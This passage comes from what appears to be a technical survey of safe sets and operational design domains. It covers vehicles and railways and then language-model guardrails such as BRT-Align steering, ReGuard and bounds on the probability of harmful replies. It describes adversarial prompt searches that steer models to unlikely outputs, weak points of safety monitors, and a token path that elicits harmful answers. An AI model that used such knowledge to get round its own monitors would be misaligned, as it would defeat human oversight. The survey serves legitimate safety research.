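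These ratios look less dramatic given the number of variables. The cart has four, so if the set keeps its shape, 6.14 times the volume makes it about 57% wider in every direction. A quadrotor is usually modeled with twelve, so 224 times the volume also makes its set about 57% wider. The larger sets also have only a statistical guarantee.

### Missing deviations and unwieldy conditions

An envelope can contain only deviations that the model can express. Meira-Góes and colleagues add transitions between existing states and leave new environment states to future work. They found the danger of unplugging the pain-relief pump because their model includes a plug. If the model doesn't include a nurse entering a dose in the wrong units, the analysis can't show whether the pump would tolerate that mistake.

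The system can change as well. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) partly addresses this for quantities that are unknown but bounded. In its train example, acceleration depends on two unknown numbers, and the controller narrows the bounds on them as it gathers data. The proof requires that tighter bounds never permit fewer actions. If worn brakes later push the true values outside the bounds, the proof no longer applies. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) addresses this kind of problem, where the model of the system itself changes over time.

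Even a correct condition may be hard to use. A computer can check estimates against TaxiNet's 301-state assumption, but printing the assumption in an airport manual would be impractical. Developers can replace such a condition with a simpler and stricter one. For the program that may buy a $70 ticket, "start with at least $80" is easy to remember and always safe, although it excludes accounts between $10 and $60 that would also be safe.

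Simplifying an envelope takes more care, because its deviations may be safe separately but not together. In the invoice example, one manager might allow the shop to bill again from the billed state, and another might allow it from the archived state. Each change appears in a tolerated deviation, but if both managers make their changes, the invoices never stop.

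## Operational design domains compared with computed safe sets

Vehicle manufacturers usually declare a simple set of conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), rather than derive a complicated one. They then design and test the vehicle for those conditions. An ODD therefore records where the designers intend the system to work, which can differ greatly from the computed safe set.

### What the standards require

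The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) quote it in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*: an ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can concern weather, location, time of day, traffic or the road. The ISO 14812 vocabulary gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction work.

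ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets out how to describe an operational design domain. It arranges the attributes of a driving situation in a tree with three main branches. Scenery includes junctions, lanes and the road surface. Environmental conditions include wind, rainfall, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements include other traffic and the vehicle itself. ISO also asks for objective boundaries, so a limit on rainfall should be a figure in millimetres per hour rather than "light rain".

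A statement in an ODD can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another attribute. A manufacturer could include roundabouts, exclude snow, and permit 25 m/s on dry roads but only 15 m/s in rain. Together, the statements define the ODD, which *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes as a subset of the "operational domain", or all the surroundings in which vehicles drive.

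No manufacturer can list every condition, so an ODD needs a default for conditions it doesn't list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in ASAM OpenODD, a format that both people and computers can read. The restrictive mode treats these conditions as outside the ODD, while the permissive mode treats them as inside. If an ODD does not mention volcanic ash, a vehicle in an ash cloud is outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one. The restrictive mode is more cautious, but a vehicle can apply it only to conditions that its sensors recognize.

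The manufacturer decides what the ODD contains, according to the industry consortium AVSC (2020). ASAM OpenODD makes the operator responsible for using the vehicle only within the ODD.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adapted the idea to machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. The paper distinguishes the operational domain, which here means the conditions for one particular system as a whole, from the ODD of the machine-learning component inside that system. If the component interprets camera images, its ODD needs extra parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Its weather limits may be stricter than the system's, because the component may perform well enough in only part of the operational domain. The permitted range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another.

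The company applying for approval defines these parameters and ranges, and subject experts review whether they are correct and complete. The training and test data must also cover the ODD. As one check, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. Dividing each of ten parameters into ten intervals makes ten billion boxes, so this check has the same scaling problem as computing a safe set on a grid. The 2024 guidance does not cover reinforcement learning, but the proposed new version that EASA (2026) opened for comment does.

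### An ODD for the braking car

Suppose a manufacturer declares the ODD "dry road, up to 25 m/s" for the car that can brake but not steer. A car travelling at 25 m/s on a dry road, 30 m from a stationary obstacle, is within this ODD, but it needs 39 m to stop, so it will crash however hard it brakes. The ODD limits the car's speed but not its distance to the obstacle, the other variable in its state. Within 100 m of the obstacle, 13% of the combinations of distance and speed that this ODD allows are unsafe.

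The manufacturer could reply that the controller is designed to keep a safe distance. If the system starts on an empty road and slows down in time for every obstacle, it will never be 30 m from one at 25 m/s. This is reasonable, but it adds an assumption about how the car enters the ODD. A human driver might switch the system on while too close to an obstacle, or a lorry might drop its load 30 m ahead. Either the ODD must exclude these events or the safety claim must allow for them.

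Adding "at least 40 m clear" repairs the ODD. The most dangerous start it now admits, 40 m from the obstacle at 25 m/s, leaves almost a metre to spare. But the condition also excludes a car 20 m away moving at 5 m/s, which needs less than 2 m to stop. The repaired ODD admits only 69% of the safe combinations of distance and speed within 100 m and up to 25 m/s.

A speed limit that depends on the clear distance does better:

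| Clear distance | Highest permitted speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m to less than 20 m | 12 m/s | 9 m |
| 20 m to less than 40 m | 17 m/s | 18 m |
| 40 m or more | 25 m/s | 39 m |

These three rules admit 90% of the safe combinations and no unsafe ones. They are an inner approximation of the viability kernel, written as conditional statements, which the standards allow. More rules would follow the kernel's edge more closely but make the list longer.

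Like the rule to stay two seconds from the wall, these rules can be impossible to keep. A car that passes the 40 m mark at 25 m/s cannot slow to 17 m/s at once, as the rules require, so it leaves the ODD. It can still avoid the obstacle, but only if it begins full braking within 0.04 seconds. The manufacturer therefore has to account for the system's reaction time when choosing the clear distance. A minimum of 65 m would allow about one second to begin braking.

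### Two kinds of error

Comparing an ODD with the true safe set gives four combinations. The table shows an example of each for the original ODD, "dry road, up to 25 m/s".

| | Safe start | Unsafe start |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | Correctly admitted: dry road, 25 m/s, 50 m away | Wrongly admitted: dry road, 25 m/s, 30 m away |
| **Outside the ODD** | Needlessly excluded: wet road, 15 m/s, 50 m away | Correctly excluded: wet road, 25 m/s, 50 m away |

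A declared operational design domain (ODD) can include unsafe starting conditions, which makes the safety claim false, and it can also exclude safe ones, which makes the system less useful. Excluding safe conditions can even lead to deaths if a tired human driver takes over where the system would have done well. A computed inner approximation of the safe set can only make the second kind of error, provided that its model of the car is right.

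Needless exclusions are also harder to discover from experience. A crash inside the ODD reveals a starting condition that should have been excluded, but a vehicle that never drives in the rain collects no evidence that it could have done so safely.

The true safe set depends on the controller, so a software update can move a start from one column of the table to the other. The controller that brakes at half strength needs 78 m to stop from 25 m/s on a dry road. With that controller, the ODD wrongly admits the start 50 m away, and adding "at least 40 m clear" is no longer enough to fix it. SAE's definition ties an ODD to a given system, but the ODD's wording stays the same when the software changes.

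A vehicle can also misjudge whether it is inside its ODD. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general models that interpret images and text could recognize the relevant conditions without special training. The test used 2,320 images of 232 concepts, including road markings, weather and hard-to-read signs. Each image was labelled for only one concept, although others might also be visible, so the test could measure how often a model missed the labelled concept but not how often it reported something that was absent. Both mistakes are dangerous, because a vehicle could miss snow that its ODD excludes or detect lane markings that its ODD requires but the road lacks.

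Brettin and colleagues propose an ODD that comes closer to a computed safe set, for vehicles that a person drives or assists remotely over a mobile network. Companies now choose where to operate these vehicles mainly by network quality, but a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee. For example, a remote operator might guide a self-driving car through a construction site that lies outside the car's ODD. If the connection fails halfway, the operator cannot control the car, and the car's own system is in conditions it was not designed to handle.

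Brettin and colleagues would therefore limit remote driving to conditions in which the vehicle can bring itself to an acceptable stop without the operator. In reachability terms, the acceptable stops are a target set, and the ODD should contain only states from which the vehicle can reach it. Deciding which stops are acceptable is difficult. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on an urban road can be unsafe because a following vehicle may crash into the stopping vehicle.

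### An ODD built from recorded data

Experts can often state the range of each parameter in an ODD, but it is harder to say how the parameters restrict one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore build the ODD from records of a system's operation. They work at the German Aerospace Center. Each record is a point xᵢ, with one coordinate for each parameter k. The method places a bell-shaped function around every record:

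αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ² )

Statisticians call such a function a kernel, though it has nothing to do with a viability kernel. It equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. The width w is larger where records lie close together, which bridges the small gaps between them, and smaller around an isolated record. The method then combines the functions into an overall *affinity*:

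α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two records each contribute 0.6 at some point and the others contribute nothing, the affinity there is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity is at least a threshold ζ.

To set the threshold ζ, the developer holds back some of the records and chooses what share of future records the ODD may exclude by mistake. With 999 held-back records and a limit of 10%, ζ is the 100th-lowest affinity among them. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below ζ. This calibration limits how often the ODD wrongly excludes a record, but a safety claim needs a limit on how often it wrongly admits one.

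A developer who has examples of conditions outside the ODD can add them as excluded points. The method then narrows the nearby kernels until the affinity at every excluded point is below a chosen limit. Unsafe regions that contain no excluded points may still be included in the ODD.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on a vertical and a horizontal version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Both had known ODDs, based on the work of Julian and Kochenderfer. Christensen's team rebuilt each ODD from recorded states and compared the result with the known one on a million test conditions, some outside the known ODD.

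| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test conditions inside the known ODD | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Threshold calibrated for 10% exclusion | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.592 | 0.461 |

Precision is the share of admitted conditions that belong to the known ODD, and almost all of them did. Recall is the share of conditions in the known ODD that the method admitted. The method missed about 41% of them for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one.

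The low recall is consistent with the 10% limit because the limit applies to new records from the same source, while the test conditions were spread over the whole known ODD, including large parts that the recorded flights never covered. Lowering the threshold almost to zero raised recall only to 0.633 and 0.655, so more varied data would help more than a different threshold.

The method has a clear advantage over a convex hull, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the records. A convex hull fills in any hole in the data, even if the hole is there because the conditions are dangerous. To test this, Christensen and colleagues removed the vertical system's records of aircraft within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They then measured how often each method wrongly admitted points from this region:

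- the convex hull admitted 54.7% of them;
- the kernel method admitted 4.2%;
- the kernel method admitted 0.55% after the researchers added the region's records as excluded points.

The last figure depends on someone knowing that the region should be excluded and having data from it. Results also depend on the threshold. In an artificial test with five parameters and 1,000 records, the method admitted 86% of the points outside the true ODD when the threshold was fixed at 0.5. With calibrated thresholds, it admitted at most 6.4% of outside points in tests that included the same five-parameter ODD.

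Christensen and colleagues warn that their ODD shows where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that do not. Suppose the records come from drivers who often follow other cars at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m, and who rarely crash because the car in front usually keeps moving. A method that uses only distance and speed would admit this state with a high affinity, although the driver could not avoid a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead. Likewise, a precision above 0.99 measures agreement with the known ODD, which is itself a declared set.

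Unlike a plain list of conditions, affinity falls gradually towards the edge of the ODD, so a developer can define warning zones in which the system alerts an operator or reduces its functions before it leaves the ODD. The value function V also changes gradually, but for the car it measures the distance left after full braking, whereas affinity measures how closely a situation resembles earlier ones. A car's affinity could therefore rise as the car moves towards an unsafe state, if the recorded drivers were often in that state.

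### How often each condition occurs

An ODD usually says which conditions can occur but not how often. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why frequency matters with an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With three dogs for every four cats, roughly the ratio in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Neither tester measured this figure, although both covered all the animals in the ODD.

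Wiesbrock divides the ODD into combinations of conditions and gives each a probability. Ten attributes with four values each make more than a million combinations, too many to specify by hand. The modeller instead states how often each value occurs overall and how one attribute affects another, for example that summer days tend to be warmer than winter days. An algorithm then computes a full probability distribution that fits these statements. Testers can draw representative test cases from this distribution, or use it to reweight old results to match a new place of use.

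Wiesbrock applies the approach to self-driving trains, which must detect obstacles on the track. A representative test estimates how often the system will fail in service, but provides little information about rare combinations of conditions. If a particular mixture of fog, low sun and a curved track occurs once in 100,000 situations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. A computed safe set does not depend on how often each state occurs, so this combination counts as much as any other.

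Railways need failure rates far below what such tests can establish. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train manufacturer Alstom explain that a train's most critical functions must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, while AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%. A model that makes one decision per second with 99% accuracy makes 36 mistakes an hour. Other parts of the train may catch most of them, but the gap between that rate and the required one is very large. The industry currently uses AI only where safety does not depend on it.

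Even with a perfect description of the ODD, testing alone would not close this gap. Showing a failure rate below one per 100 million hours with 99% confidence takes about 460 million hours of independent, representative operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would need more than 50 years.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues nevertheless want ODDs for all industrial AI, and a German specification from 2025 already defines them for rail. Their example is a model that checks photographs of welds for defects. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted by up to 5 mm. Software can check an image against these limits before the model inspects it. But if the factory later moves the camera, the engineers may have to retrain the model and revise the ODD, which is slow and expensive.

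### An operating envelope for general-purpose AI

A model that answers questions on any subject has no obvious equivalent of the weld's 5 mm. Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (March 2023, posted to arXiv in June 2026) that this makes its risk impossible to assess. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and both depend on the use. A false statement about a drug may do no harm in a novel but kill a patient in a hospital. Without an operating envelope, there are too many possible applications for an assessor to consider them all.

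Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. On this view, the developer or user of a general model should assess its risks separately for each intended use. Evaluating the model for all conceivable tasks first would be unproductive and go against established safety practice.

A separate assessment is needed even if the model does what its designers want. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for equating safety with meeting the designers' intentions, because a system can meet them and still harm other people. A car that changes lanes correctly to make a turn has done what its designers asked, but it may have forced another driver to brake sharply.

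Khlaaf proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for AI, with five categories, to describe the envelope. The last column of the table relates each category to the parts of a safety claim.

| Category | Examples | What it helps to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | Health, law, finance | Starting conditions |
| Users and agents | End users, data labellers, human overseers | Starting conditions and disturbances |
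| Vector, or the point at which problems can enter or spread | Sensors, training data, user interfaces | Disturbances |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language | Failure set |
| Assets | Data, money, computing power | Failure set |

The table shows that this ODD covers more than operating conditions. Protected characteristics and assets mainly identify who or what could suffer harm, so they help an assessor define failure. That suits Khlaaf's purpose of finding hazards systematically. An assessor must consider every category, including those that seem to pose no risk, and can add more.

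A list of categories, however, does not determine whether a particular situation is within the ODD. Suppose a school offers a tutoring assistant for "productivity and education", one of Khlaaf's application areas, and a pupil asks it how much ibuprofen a three-year-old can take. The user, the interface and the school are the same, but the question belongs to "human health". A driving ODD would settle a comparable case by checking a measured attribute against a boundary and applying a default to anything unlisted.

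The school could add such a rule, for instance one excluding every question about the dose of a medicine. Someone would have to decide whether the rule covers a chemistry exercise about the mass of ibuprofen in a tablet, and software would have to recognize the difference. Even if the software classified each message correctly, it could miss a conversation in which a pupil asks for the dose per kilogram as a chemistry exercise and later asks the assistant to multiply it by 14. The second message is harmless arithmetic on its own, so the rule would also have to depend on the earlier messages, just as the car's ODD had to include the distance to the obstacle.

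## Language models and AI agents as systems with a safe set

Computing a safe set for a language model requires a state, dynamics and a failure set, as it does for a car. The latest message is not a complete state of the tutoring assistant, because a pupil's request to multiply a number by 14 can be harmless or dangerous depending on the messages before it. Researchers have chosen the state, dynamics and failure set in several ways, all of which leave something out.

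### What counts as the state

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one, and the extended text becomes the input for the next step. The text so far is therefore a complete state. A computer usually stores it as a *key-value cache*, which holds intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat the cache as an exact but impractical state because it grows with every token. The number of possible texts is also enormous. The Llama 3 models that Pandya and colleagues used have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10⁶⁵⁴ different 128-token replies.

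Karnik and Bansal therefore use a smaller state. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a vector. Their state is the vector that layer 20 produces for the latest token. It has the same length at every step, so a neural network can learn a value function for it. But the next token also depends on cached results for earlier tokens, which the vector omits, so two texts with the same vector can continue differently. If one continuation is harmful and the other is not, no function of the vector can classify both correctly.

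For an agent, the state can instead be the part of the outside world that the agent changes, such as a bank balance or the position of a car. Pandya and colleagues take this approach, so they treat a whole sequence of tokens as a single action. Failure is then an event in the world, such as the balance falling below the user's monthly cost of living.

The agent sees this world only through text, so a guardrail has to work from an encoding of recent observations and actions. One encoding can fit several states of the world. If a shopping page shows a total of $48 but not the delivery charge, the order may or may not exceed a $50 budget. Under a cautious definition, an encoding is safe only if every matching state is safe. Pandya and colleagues mention this definition but use a single estimate of the state.

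| State | Typical failure set | What the choice loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text so far, or the cache | Harmful replies | Effects outside the text; the states are also too numerous to list |
| Hidden-layer vector | Vectors of text that a classifier marks as harmful | Earlier text that can change the continuation |
| Outside world | Overspending, collisions | The workings of the model, and anything the agent cannot observe |

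Failure is harder to define for text than for a robot's movement, because later words may change whether a reply is harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) assumes that once the beginning of a reply is harmful, the reply stays harmful whatever follows, just as a robot cannot undo hitting an obstacle. This assumption is reasonable for a reply that reveals a password, but less so for one that quotes an insult and then explains why it is wrong.

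Some harms appear only over the course of a conversation. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) describe a tutor whose explanations gradually become too advanced, and a support assistant that misses signs of self-harm risk as they accumulate over several messages. They treat the deployed model as a dynamical system with constraints on the whole interaction. A separate observer model checks each proposed reply and can block it, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They used this design for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. It gives no absolute guarantee, because the observer's estimate of the state is uncertain, and because rules such as "be empathetic" are hard to turn into tests.

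### Which outputs a prompt can reach

In 2023, theorists began to treat the prompt, the text a user gives a model, as a control input and to ask where it could steer the model. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) starts from the fact that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with a probability above zero, so strictly speaking, every such sentence is reachable, including every harmful one. The paper calls a model "controllable" if it can reach a particular meaning with a probability close to 1, and prompt engineering is the search for an input that makes it do so.

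The answer depends on how much the user can do. The paper considers a user who can write part of a sentence but has limited time, such as one working day. A user with less time can reach fewer meanings. The question is harder when the user can add text between the model's replies, as in a chat.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the reachable set for a given initial text x₀. It contains every output y that some added prompt u can produce:

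R(x₀) = {y : ∃u that steers the model from x₀ to y}

The experiments used automated prompt searches on three models, Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b. Some tokens that had been among the least likely to come next became the most likely after the search added four or fewer tokens to the prompt. So even if a model rarely produces a harmful output, a developer can't conclude that no prompt will produce it.

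If the user is an attacker, u is a disturbance, and x₀ is a safe start only if R(x₀) contains no harmful output. Finding a prompt that produces an output proves that the output is reachable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is unreachable. The paper also derives a condition that every reachable output must satisfy. An output that violates this condition is unreachable, so the condition can support a safety claim.

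In later work, Karnik and Bansal steer the model by altering its internal vectors instead of its prompt, while Nazeri and colleagues accept that a harmful reply is usually possible and try to bound its probability.

### BRT-Align and offensive text

Karnik and Bansal named their method BRT-Align after the backward reachable tube. They applied it to five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The state is the layer-20 vector. The dynamics are *greedy decoding*, in which the program always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has exactly one reply.

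A separate classifier defines failure. Its developers trained it on about 58 million tweets to estimate the probability c that a text is offensive. The margin is:

ℓ = 0.5 − c

A text with an estimated probability of 0.3 has a margin of 0.2, and a text with an estimated probability of 0.8 has a margin of −0.3 and is in the failure set.

Karnik and Bansal then trained two variants of a small neural network on recorded replies to predict the margin from the vector. The reinforcement-learning variant uses the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99 and estimates the lowest margin over the rest of the reply, as a tube requires. The supervised variant predicts only the margin of the finished reply, which corresponds to a backward reachable set.

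For Llama2-7b, the reinforcement-learning variant correctly classified 98.5% of unsafe completions and 75.0% of safe ones, compared with 96.0% and 84.0% for the supervised variant. Two earlier control-based methods were of little use as monitors in this test because one flagged nearly every completion and the other almost none.

A monitor with these rates would still raise many false alarms, because most replies are safe. On BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts about harmful subjects, 14.1% of Llama2-7b's replies were unsafe by the classifier's standard. If the reinforcement-learning variant's rates held there, 10,000 replies would produce about 1,390 correct alarms, 2,150 false alarms and 21 missed unsafe replies. About one in 300 of the replies the monitor allowed would be unsafe. The monitor would greatly reduce risk, but because it would allow some unsafe replies, its set of allowed states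 is not an inner approximation of the safe set.

Karnik and Bansal also report that the reinforcement-learning variant of the method flags harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. Its first alarm came between about the 7th and the 12th token, depending on the model. In one example, a model continued a sentence about a footballer in a restaurant, and the alarm came before another character insulted him.

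Karnik and Bansal's scoring may understate the accuracy of the monitor's reinforcement-learning variant. The variant learns to predict whether a reply will become offensive at any point, but they score it on whether the finished reply is offensive. If it flags a reply that the classifier rates as offensive halfway through but harmless at the end, that counts as a false alarm. They attribute the variant's caution to its training, which carries the worst future margin back to earlier tokens.

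### What "inevitable" means for a learned estimate

Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the states from which every control leads to failure, but they compute the value function of the model when nobody intervenes. In the terms used for the braking car, this value function describes the safe set of one fixed controller, not the viability kernel. Their method depends on this difference, because a steering filter would be pointless if no intervention could prevent the offensive reply.

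The paper also calls a harmful completion "inevitable" once V is zero or less. That would be correct if V were the exact value function of a model that uses greedy decoding and receives no intervention. But the paper's network only estimates that function, and it flagged a quarter of the completions that turned out to be safe without steering.

Many chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many replies. A value function that assumes greedy decoding describes only one of them. To cover the others, a developer would have to define V as either the worst margin over all possible replies or a probability of failure. The worst-case definition would make almost every prompt unsafe if, as *Taming AI Bots* suggests, every meaningful sentence has some chance of appearing.

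### How well the steering works

When the estimated value is at or below a threshold, BRT-Align tries random changes to the vector within a fixed radius and applies the one with the highest estimated value. It does nothing above the threshold, so it works like the least restrictive safety filters for robots. The table shows how often steering made a reply safe when the reply without steering was offensive.

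| Model | Reinforcement-learning variant | Supervised variant | Better of two earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% | 84.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama2-7b | 73.1% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% | 61.0% | 40.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% | 28.6% | 29.9% |

BRT-Align clearly improved on the earlier methods, but even the best result left about 15% of these replies offensive. Karnik and Bansal chose the threshold and radius based on performance on the BeaverTails test set, one of the three datasets behind the averages in the table. Results for new prompts could therefore be somewhat worse.

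For Qwen2-1.5B, the radius of permitted changes was 100, while the longest layer-20 vector had a length of 80, so the filter could replace a vector entirely instead of adjusting it slightly. Choosing the highest of many estimates also favours vectors whose safety the network overestimates.

The same tweet-trained classifier defines failure, labels the training data and scores the results. If it misses a kind of offence, the reported success rate won't show the mistake. An inoffensive reply also doesn't have to make sense. One steered reply included a request to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The classifier might also pass a polite falsehood or polite instructions for a crime. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that they have not covered misinformation, encouragement of self-harm or adaptive attackers.

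Steering can also affect replies that were already safe. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of safe replies over all prompts rose only from 98.1% to 98.3% in the single reported run. If the filter had repaired about two-thirds of the offensive replies and left the harmless ones unchanged, the increase should have been larger, so the filter may have made some harmless replies offensive.

### ReGuard and the consequences of actions

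Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, learns from what happens after an agent acts. Its *maximal latent safe set* is a viability kernel made up of encodings instead of states of the world:

Ω* = {z₀ : ∃π ∀t, D(zₜ) ∉ F}

Here π is a policy, z is the encoding of recent observations and actions, and D translates it into a state of the world.

In the main test, a car moves at constant speed along a simulated track with two round obstacles. A language model reads a description of the distances and angles, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car fails if it hits an obstacle or leaves the road. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train ReGuard, a Llama model with one billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action. The sign of the value serves as a monitor, and the action with the highest value is the fallback.

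| Policy that steers the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, using text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the policy that knew the car's exact position and heading. That policy still failed 13.2% of the time, and some of those failures may come from starts outside the viability kernel, where no steering could prevent failure. But the policy is itself a learned approximation, so its failure rate doesn't show how many such starts there were. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for this task, and newer models might do better.

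ReGuard performed much better than the Llama model trained on another model's safety judgements. When Pandya and colleagues replaced those judgements with the choices of the policy that had access to the true state, the training method's success rate rose from 44.4% to 81.9%. The poor result therefore came mainly from inaccurate judgements. With an accurate signal about consequences, a small model could learn to steer from text.

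### Overestimating the fallback

Pandya and colleagues compared the ReGuard monitor's assessment of each proposed action with what happened when ReGuard's fallback took over after that action. The monitor approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback kept the car safe, but it also made the dangerous mistake of approving 44% of the actions after which the fallback failed.

The paper explains that the learned value is close to the value of the policy with access to the true state, so it overestimates how well ReGuard's own fallback can recover. A monitor would make the same error if it assumed that the car's half-strength controller could brake fully. To avoid this error, a monitor needs the safe set of the fallback that will take over.

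For comparison, Pandya and colleagues tested a guardrail that could only stop the agent. They trained a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. If it predicted a failure, it ended the simulation. It had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails tested, but the agents reached the goal no more often than they did without it. The low failure rate is misleading, because a real car would keep moving after the point where the simulation ended and could still crash.

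Giving this monitor a recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because its alarms came too late. Similarly, on the hand-worked braking grid, a monitor that looks one step ahead accepts a car at speed 4 and distance 4, although the car needs a distance of at least 7 to stop. ReGuard trains its monitor and fallback together, so its alarms tend to come while the fallback can still help.

### Shops, passengers and simulators

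The shopping test was much smaller than the driving test, with only eight starting carts. ReGuard brought seven of them under budget, as did GPT-4o, and the one-billion-parameter Llama model that ReGuard is based on brought five. Even if the carts were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates would be 47% to nearly 100% for ReGuard and 24% to 91% for the base model. The test is therefore too small to establish an improvement.

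In another test, ReGuard could influence the car only by advising the driver, who was played by a second language model. It gave a sentence of advice whenever the driver's intended action looked unsafe. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who ignored any advice that did not sound urgent, it fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues had supplied ReGuard with the correct steering action, so this part of the test mainly measured how well it timed its advice and how persuasive the advice was.

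The driver is part of the dynamics here, because the same advice can keep one driver on the road and fail with another. A safety claim based on this test therefore holds for real drivers only to the extent that they react like the simulated ones.

ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports real outcomes during training. Training took 400,000 iterations for the driving task and 150 hours on one graphics processor for the shopping task. A simulated shop can reset its carts after every mistake, but an agent that negotiates contracts would need a simulator of the other party, and errors in that simulator would become errors in the safe set. Pandya and colleagues describe reliable outcome signals as an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

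Each guardrail also assumes one fixed definition of failure. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the learned safe set, but suggest that a developer could test it afterwards with conformal prediction, as Lin and Bansal did for cars.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A developer can also make a safety claim without finding a safe set. Nazeri and colleagues fix a model, a prompt x and a maximum reply length, then look for bounds on p, the probability that the reply is harmful. The only randomness is in how the program picks tokens.

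Sampling gives an upper bound on p, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure test for learned safe sets. If none of 73 replies is harmful, the two-sided 95% interval that Nazeri and colleagues use puts p at no more than 4.9%. The lower bound is zero, so the test can't reveal a rare harm that the sample missed.

Nazeri and colleagues obtain a better lower bound by treating all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens along its path. Their program searches the tree for harmful replies and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. If it finds one with a probability of one in a million and another with three in a million, then p is at least four in a million, whatever the unexplored branches contain.

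To guide the search, the program compares the model's hidden vectors for sample harmful and harmless replies. It favours likely branches whose vectors point in the harmful direction. If this guide is poor, the program may find little, but the sum is still a valid lower bound. The bound needs no confidence level because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. This test is crude, since a refusal that mentioned one of the chemicals would also count. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and one common setting for randomness, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply was about 6 in 10 million, and the upper bound was 4.9%, more than 80,000 times as large. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar prompt, one pair of bounds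 ran from 3 in 100 trillion to 28%.

The lower bound can refute a claim of safety but cannot establish one. It refutes the claim that Llama 3.2 3B responds harmfully to that prompt less than once in ten million replies. The claim that less than 1% of replies are harmful remains undecided, because supporting it would require an upper bound below 1%. Generating more replies would lower the upper bound, provided that few of them were harmful.

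The search can also reveal why a model fails. In one experiment, it found that the model produced harmful replies after an odd token, "IAA", which was unlikely but consistently among the ten most likely choices. Ordinary sampling would almost never find such a path. Developers can use the resulting replies as training data, but they would then have to recompute the bound for the retrained model.

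### From one prompt to many

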